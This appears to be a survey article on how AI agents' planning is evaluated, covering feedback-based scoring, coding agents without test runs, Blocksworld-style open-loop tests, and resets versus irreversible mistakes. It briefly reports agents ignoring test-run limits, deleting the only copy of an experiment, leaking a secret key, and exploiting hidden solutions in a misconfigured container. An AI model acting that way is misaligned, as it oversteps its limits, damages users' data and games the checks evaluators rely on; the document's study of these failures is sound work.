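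In the remaining programming tasks, some models needed no such help. When the only feedback was that the code had failed, Sonnet 4.6's Seq@5 was 17 to 26 points higher than its Pass@5, so it evidently inferred possible causes of the failure. The same feedback changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Even with fuller feedback, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions.

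This skill is largely separate from the ability to succeed through independent attempts. Across 26 pairs of models and tests, the improvement from four extra independent attempts correlated at −0.08 with the improvement from four extra attempts with feedback. The uncertainty range is wide (−0.47 to 0.31), but the results show no sign of a strong link. The difference can affect which model a developer should choose. Yen and colleagues simulated developers who picked one of four models after ten trial tasks from HumanEval Pro, a set of harder programming tasks. On average, the models picked by comparing Pass@5 solved 70.8% of new tasks with feedback, while those picked by comparing Seq@3 solved 96.8%.

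Seq@1 is the relevant score for an agent that will get only one attempt. It involves no feedback and is the same as pass@1. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 3.3% on Seq@1 and 80.0% on Seq@5.

### Coding agents without test runs

Seq@K adds feedback between complete answers, whereas Lin and colleagues removed feedback within a run. They gave 200 SWE-bench tasks to three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In one condition, they told the agents not to run tests and did not install the projects' dependencies. In the others, they told the agents to run tests at most once or at most three times, set no limit, or only reminded them of the cost of testing. The agents could read and edit files in every condition. The experiment comprised 3,000 runs.

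| Agent and task set (100 tasks each) | No tests | One test run | Three test runs | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 64% |
| Claude Code, SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| Codex, SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 73% |
| Codex, SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 14% |

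Unlimited testing raised the success rate of the two commercial agents by an average of only 1.25 points. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without it.

The two middle columns are hard to interpret because the agents often ignored the limits. Claude Code attempted more than six test runs per task when it was allowed one, and about 0.8 when test runs were banned. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked, and Claude Code solved 63%, compared with 67% without limits.

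None of the differences between no tests and unlimited tests was statistically significant, but with 100 tasks per comparison, the experiment could not rule out a modest benefit. Only one of the six comparisons was precise enough to show that any difference was probably smaller than five points.

The models may also have seen the original fixes during training, since the projects are public. Lin and colleagues checked whether the agents were reproducing them from memory by comparing the patches each agent wrote with and without tests. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, so verbatim recall cannot explain most of the successes, though approximate recall remains possible.

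To fix a bug without running the code, an agent has to predict what its change will do or write a correct change out of habit. The experiment is therefore fairly direct evidence that much of these agents' success on ordinary bugs did not depend on trial and error. An agent could still reread and rewrite its patch before submitting it, and a wrong patch did no damage. The result may not carry over to tasks that depend on facts outside the code, such as the contents of a live database.

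### The first submission and the revised one

In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) report results that at first seem to conflict with this. They scored an agent's first patch, then let the agent revise it up to five times using feedback from a test the agent could not change. In one version, a separate agent wrote the test from the bug report. In another, the feedback came from the benchmark's official tests, which agents normally never see.

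| Model fixing the bugs | First patch | Revised with generated tests | Revised with official tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified, tests by the same model | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified, tests by GPT-5.6 | 61.2% | 65.3% | 69.4% |

Feedback from the official tests added 8 to 12 points, but an agent's own tests contributed little in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, probably because such tests repeat the agent's misunderstandings. Tao and colleagues describe a bug that occurs only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case will fix and test only the ordinary one, and the test will pass. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Code and Codex, where 81% to 100% of the wrong patches had passed the tests the agent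 chose to run.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. When Qwen3.5-35B wrote the tests, only 22.2% of them both failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct code. Revising patches to satisfy these tests lowered the success rate by 3.9 points.

When an agent gets feedback from the official tests, its score depends on information that no one will have in actual use. An engineer with a perfect test for every requirement would worry much less about the agent's mistakes. The first-patch score is closer to what a user gets, but the agent may have made several edits before submitting that patch, because it could explore the code and run its own checks first.

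Developers can train a model to succeed on its first submission. Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-35B a reward of 1.5 for a correct first patch and 1.0 for a patch that became correct after revision. The trained model's first patches succeeded in 68.3% of tasks, compared with 66.4% when both kinds of success earned the same reward. Its revised patches also succeeded more often, at 72.6% compared with 71.4%, so in this case the larger reward for first patches did not weaken the model's ability to recover.

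Evaluators also use "one-shot" in a looser sense. Brueckner and colleagues gave nine models the first message from each of 178 real sessions with a scientific assistant and did not retry failed runs. They call this one-shot prompting because no user sends a second message. The agents had a command line and web access throughout, so they could run an analysis, find an error and run it again any number of times.

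### Limiting and pricing actions

Another way to discourage trial and error is to limit how often an agent can act. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases in which someone helps a patient obtain care, such as by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker. It caps each run at 150 actions to prevent brute force. The cap may not have constrained most agents much, since Claude Opus 5 averaged 71 steps and only one of the 14 models averaged more than 100. The cap also counts a question to a clinic and an irreversible release of medical records as one action each.

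Vasudevan and colleagues separated planning from execution more directly by giving two models a route through each case that the researchers had already checked. Success rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Both could carry out a good plan much more reliably than they could find one. However, a route also tells the agent whom to ask, so part of the gain may come from information the models otherwise lacked.

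ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, penalizes extra actions. A player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each completed level as the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the agent's, squared and capped at 115%. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

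ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason for as long as its other limits allow, or write a program that imitates the game and test its ideas there. The scoring therefore rewards planning, since an agent that tries out ideas this way can take fewer counted actions.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how GPT-5.6 did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It had scored low in the standard setup partly because it forgot what it had learned, not because it couldn't plan. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra with a similar memory setup used fewer actions than the human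 baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with such a setup.

The human baseline has become easier to match. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, but the September comparison used the median among players who completed the level. Even so, the best agents beat that median by half on average, a large margin that shows they now learn unfamiliar games with less trial and error than most people need.

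The score does not show whether an agent made a mistake that would have ended the run if restarts weren't allowed. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a player who loses can restart the current level, and the restart counts as one action. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. One agent explores safely for 11 actions, then solves the level in 20 more. Another loses after 10 actions, restarts, and solves it in 20 more. Both use 31 actions and score 42%.

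## Tests in which the whole plan comes first

ARC-AGI-3 penalizes extra actions, but a player who loses can still restart the level. An open-loop test does not allow restarts. The agent receives the rules of a small world, the starting state and a goal, and replies with a complete list of actions. A program called a validator then carries out the list once. The agent sees no results along the way, so it cannot react to a mistake.

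*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual checks. The validator checks that the current state allows each action, then that the goal holds at the end. If any check fails, the plan fails. Testers usually write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which they use to specify what each action requires and what it changes.

### Four blocks and one wrong step

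The standard example is Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges blocks on a table. Under the rules given in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot take a block that has another on top.

The task below is adapted from *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), with the blocks relabeled. Block A sits on B, B sits on C, and D stands alone on the table. The goal is to put B on D and C on A.

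| Step | Correct plan | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | Unstack A from B |
| 2 | Put A on the table | Stack A on D |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | Unstack B from C |
| 4 | Stack B on D | Stack B on D (impossible, because A is on D) |
| 5 | Pick up C | |
| 6 | Stack C on A | |

The mistake is in step 2, but steps 2 and 3 are both legal, so the validator doesn't reject the plan until step 4. To avoid the mistake, the agent has to work out where every block will be after each action before it moves any of them.

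An agent that acted one step at a time could recover from this mistake by putting B on the table, moving A off D and carrying on. It would finish in ten actions instead of six, whereas in the open-loop test the same mistake makes it fail the task.

### From five blocks to several hundred

Valmeekam and colleagues applied this kind of test to language models in PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark. Its Blocksworld tasks are small. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a set of 600 problems with three to five blocks, and none of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems needs more than 16 steps. Even so, early models often wrote plausible-looking plans that failed validation.

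They did even worse when researchers disguised the names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 versions of "Mystery Blocksworld". One calls the four actions "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", and another gives them meaningless names such as "tltezi". The rules stay the same, and a conventional planning program searches through possible actions without using the meaning of their names, so the change doesn't affect it. But a model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks can no longer use the names as cues. Several researchers concluded from such results that language models could not plan.

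More recent results contradict that conclusion. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight PDDL domains, including Blocksworld, elevator control and deliveries by truck. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each model got one attempt per task and no tools, while the conventional planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. They also made a disguised version of the tasks, replacing every name with a random string.

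| Solver | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. With one attempt per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks, or three percentage points, is too small to rank it above Scorpion Maidu. Their relative performance also varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in which an agent collects spanners to tighten nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On the tasks with planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

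Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so it may have drawn on solutions from training. But it lost a net seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized. Recall of familiar puzzles therefore cannot explain most of its success.

Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest plan. In one set of Blocksworld tasks, it found shortest plans for some towers of more than 100 blocks, while two conventional planners had difficulty at about 25. One of those planners had only 60 seconds per task, so the comparison favors the model. The paper's summary also overstates the results. It says the plans track the optimum almost perfectly, yet it reports that the model solved only about 58% of this set, and only 21% with a shortest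 plan.

### When the plan is supplied

A model can know what to do and still make mistakes while writing out a long plan. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this problem by removing planning from the task. They gave each model a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, the task tests only execution.

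If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. It succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for a model that gets 99% of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. A small improvement per step can therefore look like a large gain on long tasks, even if the model's planning has not changed.

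The models that Sinha and colleagues tested without reasoning fell short of this formula because they became less accurate as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

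Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. These are 2025 models, and addition is an easy case because a model can add the numbers in any order, while the steps of most real procedures have to happen in sequence.

Errors can also cluster at particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places along a line. With 13 pieces a side, the puzzle takes 195 moves. On a low reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 never finished it when each call produced one move. Repeating each call and taking a vote raised the success rate to 20%. Voting succeeded every time with 14 pieces a side, which takes more moves, so length was not the main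 difficulty. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting does not help when most of the answers are wrong.

Having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed did help, raising its success rate with 13 pieces a side to 100%. Carrying out a known strategy thus drew on the same skill as planning, which is predicting what a move leads to. Supplying the plan means the model doesn't have to find one, but it may still need some foresight.

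A low score on a long task can therefore mean that the model found no plan, that it found one but made a mistake carrying it out, or that it ran out of room to write the plan down. A tester can help distinguish these causes by recording the first invalid action and repeating the test with the plan supplied. If the score does not improve, finding the plan was probably not the main obstacle.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

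A study from Apple shows how easily these explanations get confused. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles in increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models handled small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. The paper concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve such problems.

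In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen blamed the test. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks takes some 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the Apple researchers included such cases and counted them as failures. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and most of the programs were correct.

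Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible crossings and the stacks of more than 12 disks, but defended their main finding. Solving eight disks takes only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, but the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the token limits and suggests that the models stopped early, which could explain an unfinished list of moves but not an illegal move.

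Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers used only solvable cases of River Crossing, however, it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that held four.

Output limits therefore explain the failures on the tallest stacks but not those at eight disks, which were probably failures of execution. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the solution procedure did not help, as one would expect if the models already knew it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues later completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They gave each move to a separate model call and accepted an answer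 only once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a lead of four votes reduces the error rate per move to about one in 100 million. The chance of a million correct moves in a row is then about 99%.

None of this shows that the models can plan, because the Hanoi procedure is well known and a model can recall it. The models in the Apple study also mostly failed River Crossing with three pairs, which is better evidence of a planning failure. Its solution has only 11 moves, too few for output limits or accumulated errors to matter much.

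Impossible puzzles can still be useful if the verifier accepts "no solution" as the right answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made 10 of the 50 tasks in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* unsolvable. The four models they tested, all older models that do not reason at length, identified these tasks as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 runs.

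### Searching in private

A reasoning model may try a plan in its private reasoning, find that a step is impossible, and start again several times before it answers. The validator checks only the final plan.

This is still planning, because the model discards each plan based on a prediction and changes nothing in the environment. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal definitions, where only calls to the environment are part of an agent's interaction history.

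However, the accuracy of the model's predictions limits how well the search works. In Blocksworld, the model has all the rules, so it can check a draft as strictly as the validator will. With a live database, it may be checking its plan against a wrong assumption about what a command does, and more searching will not reveal the mistake.

Evaluators should still report how much a model reasoned, because a score can depend heavily on it. In the tests by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and its failures clustered among the longest traces. At that rate, a limit of 65,536 tokens, which Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, allows for about 1,400 steps, so a failure on a longer plan might be due to the limit alone. When names were replaced with random ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer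 tasks but reasoned for much longer. The scores alone don't show most of this effect, and the extra reasoning might take too long for someone with a deadline.

Longer reasoning does not indicate better planning either. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a model to decide at each turn whether to plan, and to write down the states it expected its actions to produce. The model used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens than competitive models of similar size. During reinforcement learning, its plans extended 23% further ahead, while the share of turns on which it planned rose by only two percentage points.

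Tests are harder to classify when the agent has a simulator. Suppose the agent in the four-block example can run its draft through a copy of the validator. It submits the flawed plan, learns that step 4 is impossible, and repairs step 2. The real blocks move only once, as with a migration rehearsed on a duplicate database, but the agent found the error through the simulator's feedback rather than by thinking ahead. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the models no tools.

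The score then depends partly on the simulator's accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, gave the same agent perfect predictions, faulty predictions or none. Perfect predictions improved its choice of actions, and faulty ones made it worse than having none. An agent's score with an exact simulator may therefore not carry over to a job where only a rough one exists. Evaluators can show how much the simulator matters by reporting scores with and without it, along with the number of simulated attempts.

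### When the agent has to look first

The main objection to open-loop tests is that they can penalize an agent for lacking information that no planner could have. For example, an agent that has to rename a database column cannot write a complete plan until it knows which other parts of the system use that column. Deng, Hou and colleagues had this problem when they prepared their training data, because web browsing was so uncertain that they cut the browsing plans to at most two steps.

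Defenders of open-loop tests usually reply that the tests are meant only for fully specified tasks, in which the agent knows the rules, the starting state and the goal, and each action has a predictable effect. Blocksworld fits this description, unlike most paid work. A high score is good evidence that a model can follow a long chain of consequences under rules it has been given, but weak evidence about whether it would learn the rules of an unfamiliar system before acting on it.

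Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested a compromise, an "online" version of their tasks in which the agent may read the task description and the current state, but any action the state does not allow ends the run. In principle this is never harder than the open-loop version, because the agent can read everything, write the whole plan in private, and then carry it out. A lower score on the online version is therefore not caused by the environment.

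All four models did worse when they acted step by step. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks with a plain open-loop prompt but only 40.0% step by step. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 45.0% and 32.5%. The agents were advised to check the state when unsure, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions, and most failed runs ended with an action that was impossible at that point. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently, and each result comes from a single run on 40 tasks. Still, these agents had shown that they could solve more of the tasks by planning first, and they could have done that in the step-by-step setting too.

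## Resets and mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent can reverse any legal move in Blocksworld, so it can always correct a misplaced block. Many actions outside such puzzles are irreversible. Agents often take these actions in tests too, but resetting the environment erases the damage.

### Why pass@k needs a reset

Pass@k needs no reset when the task is to write a program or a proof, because a wrong answer changes nothing. When an agent acts on a database, the tester has to undo the first run's changes for the second run to count.

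Suppose that on each try an agent succeeds with probability p, fails harmlessly with probability h, or reaches a dead end with probability d. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Without resets, the agent can usefully try again only after a harmless failure, so its chance of succeeding within k tries is:

p + hp + h²p + … + h^(k−1)p = p(1 − h^k) / (1 − h)

If there are no dead ends, h equals 1 − p and the formula becomes the usual one for pass@k. Dead ends limit the agent's chance of success to at most p / (p + d), however many times it tries.

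For example, suppose an agent succeeds half the time, fails harmlessly 20% of the time and reaches a dead end 30% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 96.9% with resets but 62.5% without them, and further tries without resets add almost nothing. The calculation assumes that a harmless failure leaves the environment unchanged and teaches the agent nothing. An agent that learned from its failures would do better, but only when it could still try again.

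### What testers restore and what they score

Coding tests usually run in a container, an isolated copy of a file system and its programs that the tester throws away afterwards. Other tests load a snapshot, a saved copy of the environment's state. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, replaces live websites with 31 services of its own, including email, banking and team chat. An email sent during the test reaches only a simulated inbox. The tester can therefore reverse actions that nobody could reverse in real use.

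A reset works only for what the tester controls. *AgentRewind* restores the files in an agent's workspace, but it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service.

Verifiers usually check only the parts of the final state that the task is about, though some, like Thinkingbox's, also reject unrequested changes. *OSWORLD 2.0* compares the final state with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. On some tasks it also checks for side effects and reports them separately. In one case, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site with a secret access key still in the files. In another, an agent noticed that the disk had about 398 MB left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled it.

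In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in 2,518 transcripts of agents doing software, computer and science tasks. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, but the verifier passed the run because the project was built.

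Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. None was necessary for the task, and the agents acknowledged the risk in only 3% of cases. Unsafe actions were rare, occurring in at most 2.6% of runs. The count is uncertain because the audit used a keyword search to select candidates, and the two language models that judged them often disagreed.

### Task sequences without a clean start

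In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the effects of an agent's earlier actions persist. They gave three models the same tasks in two setups. In the usual setup, each task began in a fresh session. In the other, an agent worked through a sequence of tasks in one session, with its conversation and files carried over between tasks.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro. GAIA2 simulates a phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts, and its sequences had up to 20 tasks. Any change an agent made to the phone's data, including mistakes, stayed in place. The researchers ordered the tasks so that completing one correctly never made a later one impossible. SWE-Bench Pro consists of software problems, and its sequences had up to 40 problems.

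The table shows each model's results with fresh sessions, then its results in sequences. K is 5 for GAIA2 and 3 for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Model and tasks | Average success | pass@K | pass^K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, GAIA2 Search | 87.6% → 86.2% | 96.2% → 98.8% | 70.0% → 68.8% |
| Opus 4.6, GAIA2 Execution | 83.2% → 80.2% | 92.6% → 90.5% | 67.4% → 61.1% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0% → 50.2% | 56.2% → 57.4% | 44.0% → 40.0% |
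| GPT-5.4, GAIA2 Search | 90.2% → 92.1% | 98.1% → 96.9% | 76.2% → 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA2 Execution | 70.9% → 68.2% | 89.5% → 89.5% | 47.4% → 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8% → 53.6% | 60.2% → 60.2% | 44.5% → 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, GAIA2 Search | 81.3% → 76.0% | 96.2% → 96.2% | 58.8% → 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, GAIA2 Execution | 70.1% → 63.8% | 87.4% → 86.3% | 38.9% → 30.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4% → 44.3% | 59.0% → 56.4% | 41.2% → 30.5% |

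Pass@K changed by at most 2.6 points, while pass^K fell in eight of the nine comparisons, by up to 16.3 points. Average success fell in the same eight, but only two of those drops, both for DeepSeek v4 Pro, were clearly larger than the margin of error. The exception was GPT-5.4 on GAIA2 Search, where both average success and pass^5 rose. The other two models got worse on the same tasks, so the tasks alone do not explain the improvement.

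Pass@K stays almost the same partly because an agent that usually succeeds will almost certainly do so at least once in five runs, even after it becomes noticeably less reliable. If an agent's chance of success on a task falls from 80% to 70%, its pass@5 falls only from 99.97% to 99.76%, but its pass^5 falls from 32.8% to 16.8%.

The other reason is that the experiment still contains resets. Each of the five runs through a sequence began from a clean copy, so an agent that corrupted the contact list in one run still started the other four with an intact list.

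Froger and colleagues point to GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, where pass^3 fell by 7.6 points although average success barely changed. The published figures for the sequences cannot all be correct, however. If the model solved 36.9% of tasks in all three runs and another 23.3% in one or two, its average success could be at most 52.4%, but the reported figure is 53.6%. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the general pattern.

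Lasting damage is only one possible cause of the lower scores. SWE-Bench Pro agents got a fresh copy of the code at the start of every task, so broken code from one task could not cause failures in the next. In both benchmarks, models in long sessions also wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task and reused what they had made earlier. In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent wrote a script that stopped reading contacts after 130 records, then used it again in later tasks. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had read everything. The two groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not measure how much of the overall decline came from damage, false assumptions or reduced effort.

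Training can improve work in long sessions without much change to scores in fresh sessions. The researchers trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on assistant tasks and tested it on SWE-Bench Pro. After training on isolated tasks, it solved 46.3% of the problems in fresh sessions but only 24.4% in sequences. After training on sequences, it solved 48.0% and 42.0%. Training on isolated tasks placed after a long session history gave almost the same benefit, at 47.6% and 41.3%. The model therefore seems to have learned mainly to cope with a long history, rather than to avoid or repair damage.

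Resets can also hide faults in a benchmark. In a pilot with a badly configured container, agents working in sequence discovered that they could read the correct solutions from the project's hidden history. By the third task they were solving everything. Agents in fresh sessions never used this exploit, because each reset erased what they had discovered.

### Replanning and dead ends

Researchers in automated planning ran into the same problem two decades ago. The 2004 International Planning Competition included problems in which actions had uncertain outcomes. The winning program, FF-Replan, ignored the probabilities and planned as if each action's outcome were certain. Whenever something unexpected happened, it made a new plan from its current state.

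In 2007, Little and Thiébaux explained when this method should fail. They defined a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems, in which a planner that considers probabilities can do better than one that simply replans. The main reason is that some outcomes are dead ends. If the agent can always get back on course, replanning only wastes time, but it cannot help once the goal is out of reach.

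Suppose a robot can take either of two routes to a goal. The short one takes three actions, and the robot has a 30% chance of slipping on the last. The long one takes eight actions and is safe. A planner that assumes every action works will choose the short route because it takes fewer actions.

If a slip only sends the robot back to the start, the short route is a good choice. The robot needs 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, attempts on average, which comes to about 4.3 actions. It always arrives eventually, and usually much sooner than by the long route.

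If a slip drops the robot into a hole it cannot leave, the same planner still takes the short route and succeeds 70% of the time. A planner that accounts for the hole takes the long route and always succeeds. But if the tester lifts the robot out after each failure and counts the best of five runs, the first planner scores 99.8%, almost the same as the second.

A benchmark can therefore separate foresight from retrying only if it contains avoidable dead ends. If every route carried the same 30% risk, the two planners would do equally well. Without dead ends, a quick replanner may look like the better planner because it reaches the goal in fewer actions.

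### Predicting more than one outcome

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in planners that learn from images. These are not language model agents. Each uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a compact description of the scene will change after an action. The planner tests many action sequences in the model, then carries out the first part of the best one.

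Such a model usually predicts only one future. If an agent crossing thin ice will either get across or fall through, a model trained to minimize its squared error predicts the average of the two, which matches neither. The prediction doesn't include the fall, so the planner sends the agent across. The usual scoring measures how far the agent ends up from the goal, which makes the problem worse. An agent stuck in the water near the goal scores better than one halfway along a safe detour.

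Chowdhury and colleagues changed both parts. Their planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and scores the plan by its expected time to reach the goal. If the agent never arrives, the time counts as the whole episode. In their example, an episode lasts 50 steps, and the path across the ice takes 10 steps but ends in a fall half the time. Its expected time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a 20-step detour is better.

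They tested the planner in simulations where crossing a hazard typically failed half the time. The first two columns below differ only in the number of futures the planner considered. In the last column, the planner could also make its later actions depend on what it would see after the first few.

| Task | One predicted future | Eight futures | Eight futures and branching plans |
|---|---|---|---|
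| Thin ice between two rooms | 77.5% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 57.5% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Robot arm near a narrow hazard | 67.5% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Robot arm near a wide hazard | 69.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

In the paper's main comparison on the ice task, planners that sampled several futures succeeded at least 96.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the planner that predicted only one. With more computing time, the single-future planner tried about 20 times as many plans, and its success rate rose by 10 points but remained 12 points below that of the full method.

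When the researchers ran the four tasks with the hazards switched off, the planner with one predicted future succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. Its failures with the hazards on therefore came from the irreversible outcomes rather than from an inability to find the goal.

The method did worse when the planner could not find a safe route. In one task, the agent has to push a block around a pit. The full method succeeded only 13.5% of the time, while the world model's original planner, which pushed the block straight across, succeeded 37.5% of the time. The planner searched only five steps ahead, which was too short to capture the benefit of the detour.

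Minimizing expected time is also a different goal from maximizing one-shot success. The shorter of the robot's two routes has an expected time of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × L actions, where L is the length of the episode. If L is 50, the expected time is 17.1 actions, so the eight-action route is better. If L is 15, it is only 6.6, and a planner that minimizes expected time will choose the short route despite its 30% chance of permanent failure. A tester who cares about permanent failures should therefore score them directly rather than as lost time.

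### Sokoban, NetHack and other tests with permanent mistakes

Sokoban is the usual puzzle for testing whether an agent avoids dead ends. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small maze. *PACE* (2026) explains that mistakes can be permanent because the player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. In a sliding-tile puzzle, by contrast, the player can reverse any move.

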